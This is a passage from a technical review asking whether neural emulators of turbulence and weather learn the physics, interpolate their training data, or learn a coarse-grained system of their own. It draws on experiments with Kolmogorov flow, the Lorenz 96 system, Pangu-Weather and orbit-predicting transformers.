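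That last comparison is the best evidence for the interpolation argument in a real turbulent flow, because it separates the effect of where the data lie from the effect of how much data there is. It also limits the argument. The architecture and the type of loss stayed the same, so the U-Net could represent a much better map than the one it first learned. But the gain doesn't show that the network found the equations, since a network interpolating over a wider region would also last longer before failing. The gain also depends on which states are added. When the researchers added states from further into the network's rollouts, its predictions began to freeze again.

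### Forecasting by copying the past

Analogue forecasting, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried on atmospheric records in 1969, is the purest form of interpolation and uses no neural network. The forecaster finds the past state most similar to today's and predicts that whatever followed it will happen again.

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the error. If today's state is $v_0$, the closest recorded state is $v_n^\dagger$ and the largest Lyapunov exponent is $\lambda$, then after time $q$ the forecast is wrong by about

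$$|v_n^\dagger-v_0|\,e^{\lambda q}.$$

Copying the recorded future adds no error of its own, since that future obeyed the true dynamics. All the error comes from the initial mismatch, which chaos amplifies. On an attractor of dimension $D$, halving the distance to the nearest recorded state takes about $2^D$ times as much data and extends the forecast by only $\ln 2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent.

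For weather, $D$ is large. If a random past day has a one-in-ten chance of matching today on each independent pattern, its chance of matching on all twenty of twenty such patterns is one in $10^{20}$. One well-known estimate is that finding two states that match over an area such as the Northern Hemisphere, to within observational error, would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. Neural weather models train on about 40 years of data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one whose forecasts stay useful for nine days. That model can't be making its forecasts by looking up whole past states of the atmosphere.

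Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply to the estimate by arguing that nearest-neighbour copying is an inefficient way to learn. A network fits a smooth function to all the examples at once, so each example also informs predictions for states that don't closely resemble it. Networks can also learn about a type of event in one region from similar events in others, which greatly increases the number of useful examples. Both points count against the idea that emulators are lookup tables, but a smooth fit can still be an interpolation. Rule A in the heat example is smooth but wrong at $k=8$. Learning across regions is better evidence of a general rule, because it requires a network to respond to the local state of the air rather than its location, though that rule could still be statistical.

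### Copying against trained networks at a higher Reynolds number

Copying is also a useful baseline for trained emulators. *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (Shi, 2026) compared the two on a forced two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow on a 64 by 64 grid. The data for training and copying came from 4,000 simulations at a Reynolds number of about 1,000. Each method had to predict ten frames from the ten before them in test flows at a Reynolds number of about 10,000.

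| Method | How it predicts | Error at $Re\approx10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Repeats the last known frame | 61.08% |
| FNO | Trained network, 466,000 weights | 46.68% |
| Retrieval by main patterns | Matches on the 36 dominant patterns, adds the change that followed | 41.77% |
| Retrieval on raw fields | Finds the most similar stored frame, copies the next one | 41.01% |
| Retrieval in a learned space | Matches on 64 numbers from a trained compression network, adds the change that followed | 38.34% |
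| U-Net | Trained network, 7.8 million weights | 34.72% |

At the Reynolds number it trained on, the FNO's error was 1.11%, lower than the U-Net's 3.00%. At ten times that number, the FNO did worse than copying stored examples, the crudest form of interpolation. The U-Net did better than any form of copying, so it had learned something useful for the new flows that the stored examples alone didn't supply. However, more training at the old Reynolds number didn't improve its predictions at the new one, which fits the interpolation argument well. In one run, going from 10 to 50 passes through the data cut the U-Net's error on familiar flows from 3.32% to 1.47%, while its error on the new flows stayed at 33.86%.

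The results are weaker evidence on whether either network had learned the equations at the original viscosity, because neither received the new viscosity as an input. A perfect solver that kept the old viscosity would also have made errors on the new flows. Shi's comparison doesn't include one, so nobody can tell how much of the 34.72% or 46.68% comes from a wrong viscosity and how much from a badly learned map. The comparison between the two networks is also hard to interpret, since the U-Net has about 17 times as many weights. Shi doesn't claim that any method learned physics that holds across Reynolds numbers, and at a Reynolds number of 100,000 even retrieval in the learned space did slightly worse than persistence.

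Shi also tested why copying worked as well as it did. At each step, the method searched for a match to the true current state instead of to its own prediction, which would be impossible in real use. The error fell from 38.34% to 26.49%, so drift, in which the method's own errors lead it to worse and worse matches, accounts for a little under a third of the error. The change that followed the matched state pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to the true change (1 would be the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). When the method searched with its own predictions, the similarity fell from 0.84 to −0.07 within ten steps.

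Directions transfer because raising the Reynolds number in this benchmark changes only the viscosity in the equations. The fluid still carries its own velocity along in the same way, and the force is the same, so stored changes from one flow are partly right for the other, even if a method doesn't represent why. Even at the ideal size, a change whose cosine with the true one is 0.84 misses it by $\sqrt{1-0.84^2}$, or 54% of the true change's length. The copied changes weren't the ideal size, averaging 41% of the size of the true ones.

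### Models that predict orbits without Newton's law

The best-known experiment on whether a network learns the underlying law when it learns to predict accurately uses planets rather than fluids. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.9999, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

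The researchers then tested what the network had learned by briefly training it on new tasks, using small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are all that Newtonian mechanics needs. A network that represented orbits in those terms should generalize from these datasets much as a model given those quantities directly would. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

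They also retrained it to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A model that received the true physical state recovered Newton's law every time.

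Part of this failure may come from the test. A planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, so its orbit contains almost no information about that mass, which the force formula needs. The missing information explains less well why the force in the formulas doesn't fall off with the square of the distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated which design choices were responsible. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of learned numbers, initially random. Neighbouring positions therefore started out unrelated, and training related them only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to stop errors from building up.

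The network's internal representation depended mainly on how many earlier positions it received as input. With 100, simple linear readouts of its internal activity recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly ($R^2\approx0.998$), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force readout rose to 0.999 and the ellipse readout fell to about 0.9. The network with the longer history was fitting curves, as Johannes Kepler did before Isaac Newton explained them, and it made better long-range predictions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the network that represents the force less well.

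The success with two positions is partly built in. For a short time step, the next position is approximately

$$r_{n+1}\approx 2r_n-r_{n-1}+a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. The two positions supply everything except $a$, so an accurate network has little choice but to compute it. A linear readout also shows only that the quantity is present, not that the network uses it.

Most fluid emulators predict from the current state or a few recent ones, so they are more like the network with two positions than the one with 100. They have little history to fit a curve to, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found may not apply to them.

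## The case that emulators learn a coarse-grained system of their own

AI weather models don't fit either of the views so far very well. They forecast too well to be copying past weather, but they don't reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in accurate solvers of the atmosphere's equations. Training data leave out small eddies, fast changes and many variables. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network trained on these data learns the dynamics, including the chaos, of the simpler system that remains, which would explain both facts.

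Leaving out such detail is called coarse-graining, and it is unavoidable in practice. Most global AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a reanalysis) made by continually correcting a physics-based model with observations. That model's grid points are about 31 km apart, too far to resolve individual thunderstorms, and emulators usually use its output at intervals of 6 to 24 hours.

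Two variables are enough to show how a network can cope with missing parts. Suppose the data contain a slow variable $x$ but not a fast one, $y$, and that

$$\dot x = ax+by,\qquad \dot y = cx-dy,$$

where $d$ is large. Within a time of about $1/d$, $y$ settles close to $(c/d)\,x$, so $\dot x\approx(a+bc/d)\,x$. A network that sees only $x$ can learn the rate $a+bc/d$, which includes the average effect of $y$, without any sign that $y$ exists. Physics-based weather models have to add the effects of unresolved motions through separate formulas, called parameterizations, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard as the main source of error in how those models are built.

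An emulator that leaves out the fast motions also avoids a source of error. These motions are chaotic in a real flow, so a solver's errors in them grow quickly and spread to the large scales.

### How small scales limit a forecast

Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this spread of errors puts a fixed limit on weather forecasting. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. In turbulence with a $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum, an eddy of size $\ell$ has a velocity proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$, so it turns over in a time proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Halving the size cuts the time to 63%. Suppose an error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to disturb eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in time $T$, an error that starts in extremely small ones ruins the forecast of the largest after about

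$$T\,(1+0.63+0.40+0.25+\dots)\approx 2.7\,T.$$

An error that starts in eddies one-eighth the size of the largest takes $2.3\,T$ to reach the largest eddies. Perfect knowledge of all smaller eddies would delay it by only another $0.4\,T$. Lorenz estimated the atmosphere's predictability limit at about two weeks.

This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it is stronger than ordinary chaos. In the three-variable Lorenz system, all tiny errors grow at the same average rate, so a more accurate initial state always allows a longer forecast.

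To tell the two apart, researchers run several forecasts from almost identical states and measure how far they separate. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy,

$$\mathrm{DKE}=\operatorname{var}(u)+\operatorname{var}(v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is over the set of forecasts. They then repeat the experiment with smaller initial differences. Making those a thousand times smaller lowers the starting DKE a million times. In ordinary chaos the new curve is the old one shifted down, and at a growth rate of 1.7 per day, typical of large weather systems, it needs $\ln(10^6)/1.7\approx 8$ days to reach the level where the old one began. With the butterfly effect, the smaller differences grow faster, and most of the gap closes within a day or two.

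### AI weather models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran this experiment on Pangu-Weather, an early AI model that slightly outperformed the leading physics-based forecasts. They compared it with ICON, a solver from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Each model made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, with starting conditions that differed by either the current uncertainty about the weather or 0.1% of it.

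When the forecasts started with full-size differences, ICON and Pangu-Weather broadly agreed on how fast they separated and where. When the initial differences were tiny, the difference kinetic energy (DKE) in the finest version of ICON rose by about five orders of magnitude in twelve hours. In Pangu-Weather it rose by a factor of 3.1 in three days, which left it five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Pangu-Weather's forecasts separated in nearly the same places whatever the size of the initial differences, and for the tiny ones its map of separation had a correlation of at most 0.06 with ICON's. Taken literally, Pangu-Weather's behavior implies that better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely.

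One early model on one date is weak evidence, so *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested six AI models of very different design, though from the same date. It looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, such as fast early error growth, error growth concentrated where it is raining, and a limit to how much a better initial state improves the forecast. ICON showed all six, at least roughly, but no AI model did so consistently.

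Rounding errors on graphics processors caused the fast early error growth seen in some of the AI models. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. This was surprising for NeuralGCM, because it solves the fluid equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network only for the rest. As the initial error shrank, predictability in ICON levelled off at 12 to 13 days, but in the AI models without the rounding noise it kept increasing. After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models, so the AI models do reproduce the slower chaos of large weather systems.

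Models that generate their own range of forecasts haven't clearly fixed the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them and found faults in how three transfer energy between scales. In all four, differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the paper reports that the models poorly reproduce the fast initial growth at small scales. The evidence for this is limited. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences already as large as they could get, so only NeuralGCM's had room to grow, and they didn't.

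### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues added a test they call backcasting. They trained one network to predict the weather a day ahead and an identical one, on the same data with the pairs reversed, to predict the weather a day earlier. They then ran each network step by step. By the usual standard, predictions are useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal is at least 0.6. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, the forecasts were useful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5.

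Backcasting shouldn't work at all in a system with friction, as the heat equation shows. With the constants of the earlier example, a wave with $k$ cycles shrinks as $e^{-0.01k^2t}$, so running the equation backwards makes it grow as $e^{0.01k^2t}$. A rounding error of $10^{-16}$ then reaches size 1 after about $37/(0.01k^2)$ time units, which is 58 for $k=8$ but only 0.37 for $k=100$. A finer grid makes the errors grow faster because it includes waves with larger $k$.

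Chaotic systems are also hard to run backwards. Lorenz's three-variable system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.57. Forwards, errors grow at a rate of about 0.91, and the strong contraction pulls nearby states onto the attractor. Backwards, the signs flip, and a solver fails because errors grow 16 times as fast and nearby states move away from the attractor.

The networks avoid blowing up because they estimate which state in the data most plausibly came a day before the present one, instead of running an equation backwards. Those states all lie on or very near the attractor, so the networks never have to represent the directions in which a reversed solver blows up. Coarse-graining also removes the small scales where friction is strongest.

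Motions missing from the data act on the rest much like noise, which helps to explain why the past is recoverable. An example is $\dot x=-ax+\eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise, after it has run long enough for its statistics to stop changing. The best guess for the value a time $t$ ahead is $x\,e^{-at}$. The best guess for the value a time $t$ ago is the same, because an unusually large value was probably a chance excursion from near zero. Without the noise, the only possible past value is $x\,e^{at}$, which grows exponentially with $t$.

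If this account is right, the gap between forecasts and backcasts measures the irreversibility that remains in the data, and it should be widest where irreversible processes such as storm heating are strongest. On ERA5, the forecast horizon was 1.53 times the backcast horizon in the tropics and 1.35 to 1.39 times at higher latitudes. The ratio was also highest in the tropics for the other two variables that Hassanzadeh and colleagues checked. In PlaSim, a simpler climate model that they also emulated, only two of the three variables clearly showed this pattern.

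Backcasting alone can't show whether an emulator has learned a system or is interpolating, because an analogue forecaster can also backcast by finding the most similar past day and reporting what came before it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that a video plays backwards as easily as forwards, and address it by varying how complete the training data are.

### Twelve networks on one simplified atmosphere

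For this they used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, which has 8 slow variables $X_i$ arranged in a ring, each coupled to 32 fast ones:

$$\dot X_i = X_{i-1}(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})-X_i+20-\sum_{j=1}^{32}Y_{i,j},$$

$$\dot Y_{i,j} = -100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1})-10\,Y_{i,j}+X_i.$$

The products represent advection, the terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ represent friction, which is ten times as strong on the fast variables, and the 20 represents steady forcing. Researchers usually equate one unit of time with five days of weather, so the solver's step corresponds to 36 minutes.

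The twelve networks had the same design and squared-error loss, and each was trained on 9 million samples. Half made forecasts and half made backcasts. Half received only the slow variables, as a weather model represents only large scales, and the rest received all the variables. Each network's time step was 1, 5 or 10 solver steps.

The networks with the least complete data behaved like AI weather models, with accurate forecasts, usable backcasts and no butterfly effect. The networks with complete data behaved much more like the equations. Their backcasts blew up, and tiny differences between their forecasts grew very fast. The table gives how fast a tiny error in the slow variables grows, and the doubling time implied by the five-day convention.

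| System | Growth rate per unit of time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network, all variables, solver's step | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network, slow variables only, solver's step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network, slow variables only, ten solver steps | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The rates vary a lot between starting states, but the gap between the complete and incomplete data is much larger than that variation. This gap is also the best evidence for this view, because the networks have the same architecture and loss, so neither can explain it.

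The result for forecast skill is harder to interpret. In the slow variables, the network with the most complete data had about seven times the error of the network with the least. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the rapid error growth that the complete network had learned. But the complete networks were also less accurate over a single step. At the solver's step, their error in the slow variables was 0.038, against 0.0056 for the network that saw only those variables. More information can't make a perfect predictor worse, so a network that had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8 learned its task less well. Some of the sevenfold difference must come from this larger one-step error, although fast error growth would have magnified it.

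### Pangu-Weather at shorter time steps

Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison in a full-scale model because its developers released four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each on its own, without retraining. Useful forecasts lasted 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Tiny differences grew slowly in the 24-hour network, whatever their size. In the 1-hour network they grew quickly, at a rate that depended on their size, which is close to what ICON produces. Differences in the 1-hour network grew fastest at the smallest scales, levelled off there, and then spread to larger ones.

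With a shorter time step, Pangu-Weather appears to regain the butterfly effect, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they are not claiming that it does. A shorter step restores fast changes but not the small eddies that ERA5 lacks. In the Lorenz 96 experiments, errors still grew slowly in networks without the fast variables, even at the solver's time step. This suggests that a shorter step alone should not have restored the effect in Pangu-Weather.

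The 1-hour network also produces too much small-scale variation. The mean squared difference between two unrelated weather states is twice the variance of either, so differences between forecasts should stop growing at that level. At the smallest scales, the 1-hour network's differences exceeded that level, so the network was generating variation that ERA5 barely contains. The differences didn't always grow fastest where it was raining. The network could also behave unphysically near the poles, so the researchers left out latitudes above 60°.

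Ordinary instability could cause much of this. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for a simulated year and found that the unstable ones amplify rapidly varying small-scale energy, while the stable ones smooth away added noise. The turbulence emulator that Dai and colleagues tested also amplified small-scale noise, which friction should have removed. Errors in an emulator like that would also grow fast, but for reasons unrelated to the physics of storms.

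The loss of skill also has a simpler possible cause. A two-day forecast takes 48 steps of the 1-hour network, while a nine-day forecast takes nine steps of the 24-hour network, so the short-step network has many more chances to add its own errors. Pangu-Weather's developers knew that accuracy worsens with shorter steps and meant the short-step networks only to fill in the hours between longer steps. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) also found that a small-step emulator depended strongly on choices such as the input variables and the number of past frames. The Pangu-Weather experiment therefore confirms a trade-off between accuracy and fast error growth in a real weather model, but it is weak evidence that coarse-graining is the reason.

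### Other explanations for the missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig attribute this to errors in the training data, combined with the loss. The error in a reanalysis is about a thousand times as large as the tiny differences in their experiments, so each training state is consistent with a range of possible true states, and the network learns roughly the average outcome over that range. Two almost identical inputs correspond to almost the same range, so they lead to almost the same forecast.

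Hassanzadeh and colleagues have good evidence that emulators can miss the butterfly effect without reanalysis errors in their training data. The effect was still missing when the data came straight from PlaSim and Lorenz 96 simulations, with no observational corrections.

Their argument that the squared-error loss doesn't cause the missing butterfly effect is weaker. They note that networks trained with this loss did show butterfly-like growth when the Lorenz 96 data were complete. But complete data allow only one next state, so there were no alternatives for the loss to average. It could still blur forecasts when incomplete data allow several. Generative models are a better test because they don't average outcomes, and both Hassanzadeh and colleagues and Selz and Craig found no physically consistent butterfly effect in those they examined. However, both groups fixed the models' random numbers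 so that only the initial states would differ. If the random numbers stand in for the missing small scales, fixing them also made those scales nearly identical in every forecast.

Blurring may also account for part of the forecasts' accuracy. Squared error penalizes a forecast twice for putting a sharp storm slightly in the wrong place, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues showed in *On the effective resolution of AI* that smoother forecasts therefore get better squared-error scores, especially at long range.

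The hardest result for the coarse-graining account to explain comes from ICON. Selz and Craig ran it with grid points 80 km apart, which made its wind fields about as smooth as those of most of the AI models. It still showed the butterfly effect, so coarse resolution alone doesn't remove the effect. At that resolution, ICON still computes the effects of convection at every step, at most 144 seconds apart, so small changes in the weather can quickly alter where storms break out. Small changes can't grow this way in an emulator that has learned only the average effect of convection over several hours. The two groups' explanations are more similar than they seem, since in both the network averages over something missing from its input.

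A bolder version of the view is that AI weather models follow different physical laws from those in solvers. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) found that models with different designs make accurate and inaccurate forecasts on similar occasions and represent the atmosphere in similar ways internally. This is consistent with all of them having learned one system from the same data. The paper proposes laws in which the points of a network's internal grid behave like particles moving towards a minimum of energy, but these laws are still a hypothesis.

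### Lost scales as memory and noise

The two-variable example also shows what a network misses when it learns only an average effect. Solving for $y$ exactly and putting the result into the equation for $x$ gives

$$\dot x(t)=a\,x(t)+bc\int_0^t e^{-ds}\,x(t-s)\,ds+b\,e^{-dt}\,y(0).$$

The equation is still exact. The first term depends on the present, the second on the past of $x$, and the third on the initial value of $y$, which anyone who sees only $x$ must treat as random. In the 1960s, the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig showed that removing variables from any such system likewise leaves a term for the present, a memory term and a term that acts as noise. If $y$ is fast enough, the memory term shrinks to the average effect $bc/d$ and the noise term soon vanishes. Turbulence has no clean gap between slow and fast motions, so its memory lasts.

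Emulator builders can use this to restore some of what coarse-graining removed. In *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (2025), networks that used past states reproduced the accelerations of particles in turbulence better than memoryless networks twice their size. *Discrete-time reduced-order modeling of multiscale turbulent systems* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. After fitting a memoryless model, the researchers fit simple linear equations to its leftover errors and drive those equations with random noise. Randomness can also restore fast error growth. In earlier work, Selz and Craig sped up error growth in coarse physics-based models by adding random convection.

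A memoryless emulator can be wrong over many steps even if it learns each step perfectly. Spitzer, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations*, proved this for smooth deterministic systems in which the emulator sees only the large scales. Over a short step of length $\delta$, the hidden scales push the visible state by an amount proportional to $\delta$. In the real system the pushes persist, so over a total time $T$ they add up to an amount proportional to $T$. An emulator without memory draws a new random push at each of its $T/\delta$ steps, and these largely cancel, leaving a total of about $\delta\sqrt{T/\delta}=\sqrt{T\delta}$. As the steps get shorter, this total goes to zero, and the emulator approaches a deterministic flow that follows the average velocity.

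That average flow gives an emulator's "own system" a precise meaning. The Lorenz 96 networks that were given only slow variables at the solver's time step come close to this flow, since they were deterministic and trained on squared error. The average flow also adds to the doubts about Pangu-Weather, because an ideal 1-hour network trained on coarse data should approach a smooth average flow, without sudden bursts of error growth.

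Long steps avoid the loss of memory but are harder to learn. Spitzer and colleagues measured the trade-off by taking one coarse state of a two-dimensional frictionless flow, adding 10,000 different sets of small eddies, and running a solver from each. A generative emulator that jumped straight to the final time produced realistic-looking flows with the wrong large-scale pattern. Splitting the forecast into ten steps cut its error, measured as a distance between the predicted and true distributions, from 57 to 16. For a dye carried by a fixed flow, which is easy to predict in one jump, splitting only raised the error, from 8.7 with a single step to 75 with forty. Some of that increase may come from accumulated learning errors or from less varied training data, since the researchers kept the total number of training pairs fixed.

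Spitzer and colleagues' theory also complicates the idea that coarse data contain one simplified system for a network to find. Taking many exact short steps doesn't generally give the same result as taking one exact long step, so two perfect memoryless emulators trained on the same coarse data with different time steps would give different forecasts.

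## Whether nearby flows diverge as the equations require

Each of the three views implies a different response to a small change in the starting state. An emulator that has learned the governing dynamics should satisfy $N=\exp(A\Delta t)$, so nearby states should drift apart at the right speed and in the right spatial patterns. An emulator that interpolates should respond about correctly to disturbances that resemble the differences between its training states. Its response to any other disturbance could be too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, because no training example shows how the flow responds. An emulator that has learned a coarse-grained system should produce nearby forecasts that separate too slowly, as weather models without the butterfly effect do, but only if its training data leave something out.

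The cleanest tests therefore use simulations that resolve every scale and store the whole state, so coarse-graining cannot explain errors in how an emulator's forecasts diverge from one another.

### 256 versions of each starting state

Li and colleagues ran such a test on Kolmogorov flow, on a grid of 128 by 128 points with a viscosity of 0.01. They describe the flow by its vorticity $\omega$, which measures how fast and in which direction the fluid spins at each point. Here the vorticity field at one instant determines all the later flow. The emulators predict this field at intervals of 0.2 time units, or 100 solver steps.

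The starting states came from an archive of 8,192 unrelated snapshots of the flow. The researchers used 416 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. Around each test state they built 256 neighbours, each made by adding a scaled-down difference between two other archive snapshots. The typical size of the change was 0.003, while vortices that count as extreme in this study have a vorticity of at least 10. The emulators started after the DNS had run for ten stored steps from each neighbour. The DNS then continued alongside them, giving 12,288 reference trajectories.

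These disturbances are mild because differences between real flow states point roughly along the directions in which the flow naturally varies, and ten steps of DNS bring the disturbed states even closer to the attractor. Emulators should therefore handle them better than arbitrary noise, even if they only interpolate statistical patterns.

### Splitting rollout error into new and inherited parts

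As before, the rollout error is $e_k=\hat u_k-u_k$. The error at the next step, $e_{k+1}=r_{k+1}+h_{k+1}$, is the sum of a new part, $r_{k+1}=f_\theta(\hat u_k)-F(\hat u_k)$, and an inherited part, $h_{k+1}=F(\hat u_k)-F(u_k)$.

Taking the squared size of both sides and subtracting $\lVert e_k\rVert^2$ gives the change in squared error over one step:

$$\lVert e_{k+1}\rVert^2-\lVert e_k\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert h_{k+1}\rVert^2-\lVert e_k\rVert^2}_{g}+\underbrace{\lVert r_{k+1}\rVert^2}_{j}+\underbrace{2\langle h_{k+1},r_{k+1}\rangle}_{c}.$$

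The term $g$ is the growth or decay of the old error under the true dynamics, $j$ is the size of the emulator's new error, and $c$ is the interaction between the two, which is negative when the new error opposes the old one. The forecast starts with no error, so summing over all the steps gives $\lVert e_k\rVert^2=G+J+C$, where $G$, $J$ and $C$ are the running totals of $g$, $j$ and $c$. The identity is exact however large the errors become, but it requires an extra DNS step from every state the emulator predicts.

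For example, suppose the current rollout error has size 1, the true dynamics shrink it to 0.8, and the emulator adds a mistake of size 0.5 at right angles to it. Then $g=-0.36$, $j=0.25$ and $c=0$, and the new rollout error is $\sqrt{0.89}\approx0.94$. The error has fallen even though the emulator's mistake in this step was half the size of the existing error.

This happened in practice. The table shows the split after 20 steps for four emulators, averaged over the 48 test cases. PDE-Refiner is a generative emulator that cleans up each prediction in several denoising passes, and AFNO is related to the FNO and works on patches of the field.

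| Emulator | Squared rollout error | Inherited, $G$ | Fresh, $J$ | Interaction, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| U-Net, four past frames | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| AFNO, four past frames | 0.907 | 0.584 | 0.162 | 0.161 |

The FNO's squared rollout error was less than a quarter of the U-Net's, even though the new errors it made at each step summed to six times the U-Net's. The flow amplified the U-Net's small errors until the total was 34 times their sum, but it barely amplified the FNO's, probably because they lay mostly in directions that the flow damps. The FNO's training would encourage this, since the loss covered ten consecutive steps and so penalised growing errors more than fading ones.

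The FNO had the lowest rollout error of the tested emulators over the first 100 steps, but after step 140 some of its forecasts blew up in three of the 48 cases. In the worst case, 50 of the 256 forecasts failed. Between steps 60 and 100, the rollout errors of those 50 forecasts were almost identical to those of the forecasts that did not fail, so rollout error alone would have given no warning. However, the new errors they introduced were consistently larger.

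A short calculation shows what the larger mistakes could mean. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the emulator's one-step error at the true state, $N$ its Jacobian and $M$ the Jacobian of the true flow map, then to first order

$$r_{k+1}\approx\varepsilon_k+(N-M)\,e_k.$$

Li and colleagues' local error therefore includes the emulator's wrong response to its own earlier errors. Two forecasts with equally large errors can differ in $r$ because one error points in a direction where $N$ is badly wrong. The split doesn't separate this cause from a larger $\varepsilon_k$.

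### Training that makes forecasts too similar

DPOT, one of the pretrained models, learns to predict the clean next state from a noisy present one. Li and colleagues compared it with a copy trained without the noise. Training with noise lowered the rollout error, but it also made each set of 256 forecasts spread out less than it would in the DNS. Over the first 32 steps, this reduced spread moved the set further from the true one, so the lower error did not come from a better response to the disturbances.

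One variable is enough to show why. Suppose a quantity $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in the training data and its true next value is $au$. A network that receives $u$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, and has to predict $au$, does best with the rule $b\,(u+\text{noise})$, where

$$b=\frac{a\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

If disturbances truly grow by 10% a step ($a=1.1$) and the noise is 30% as large as the natural variation, the learned factor is $b\approx1.01$, or growth of only about 1% a step. In a direction where the training states hardly vary, $b$ is close to zero. This makes rollouts more stable and is nearly correct for disturbances that friction removes anyway, but it is wrong for disturbances that should grow.

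Most of the tested emulators squeezed their forecasts in the first 32 steps. In the next 32, the emulators that squeezed their forecasts most were usually the ones that moved them closest to the true set. Squeezing lowers squared error, just as smoothing a weather forecast does.

Generative emulators have the opposite problem, too much divergence, if their random numbers differ between forecasts. After 32 steps, forecasts from ACDM, a diffusion model, spread 0.81 times as widely as the DNS when they shared the same random numbers, and 10.6 times as widely when they did not. None of that extra spread was physical, because Kolmogorov flow is deterministic and the emulator received the flow's full state.

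### The right spread in the wrong directions

The next test compares the shapes of the differences between forecasts. At each time, Li and colleagues subtracted the average of the 256 fields and found the few spatial patterns that account for 90% of the remaining variation, typically three between steps 50 and 90. They then measured the overlap between the space spanned by the emulator's patterns and the space spanned by the DNS's. An overlap of 1 means that forecasts and reference flows separate along the same directions, and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular.

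| Emulator | Squared rollout error | Spread relative to DNS | Overlap with DNS patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| U-Net, four past frames | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| AFNO, four past frames | 3.54 | 1.30 | 0.03 |

The U-Net's forecasts spread almost exactly as much as the real flows and in the right number of directions, but the directions were almost entirely wrong. The U-Net would still have passed a check of ensemble spread, a common test in forecasting.

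An imperfect overlap doesn't by itself show that an emulator is wrong, since 256 flows give only an estimate of the true patterns and the DNS has a finite grid. To account for the first problem, the researchers ran DNS ensembles of 1,024 flows, drew 256 at random 100 times, and recorded the overlap that 95% of the draws exceeded. To account for the second, they ran the solver on coarser grids, 64 by 64 and 96 by 96. The emulators' typical overlap fell far below both benchmarks.

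However, the table gives the same ranking by rollout error as by overlap, so a low error did go with better directions. The relation is loose, though, since one measure can improve while the other worsens. When the researchers trained the FNO on 104 starting states with four slightly different versions of each, instead of 416 separate states, its overlap improved from 0.62 to 0.69 but its error worsened from 0.20 to 0.35. Training on clusters of nearby flows, which might be expected to teach an emulator how such flows separate, helped PDE-Refiner but made the U-Net and AFNO worse on both measures. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

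### Extreme vortices from the wrong starting states

An extreme event in this study is a connected patch of fluid, all spinning the same way with $|\omega|\ge10$, that covers at least 0.5% of the domain. For each starting state and time, the probability of an event is the fraction of the 256 flows that contain such a patch. Averaged over all starting states and times, the DNS probability was 3.6%.

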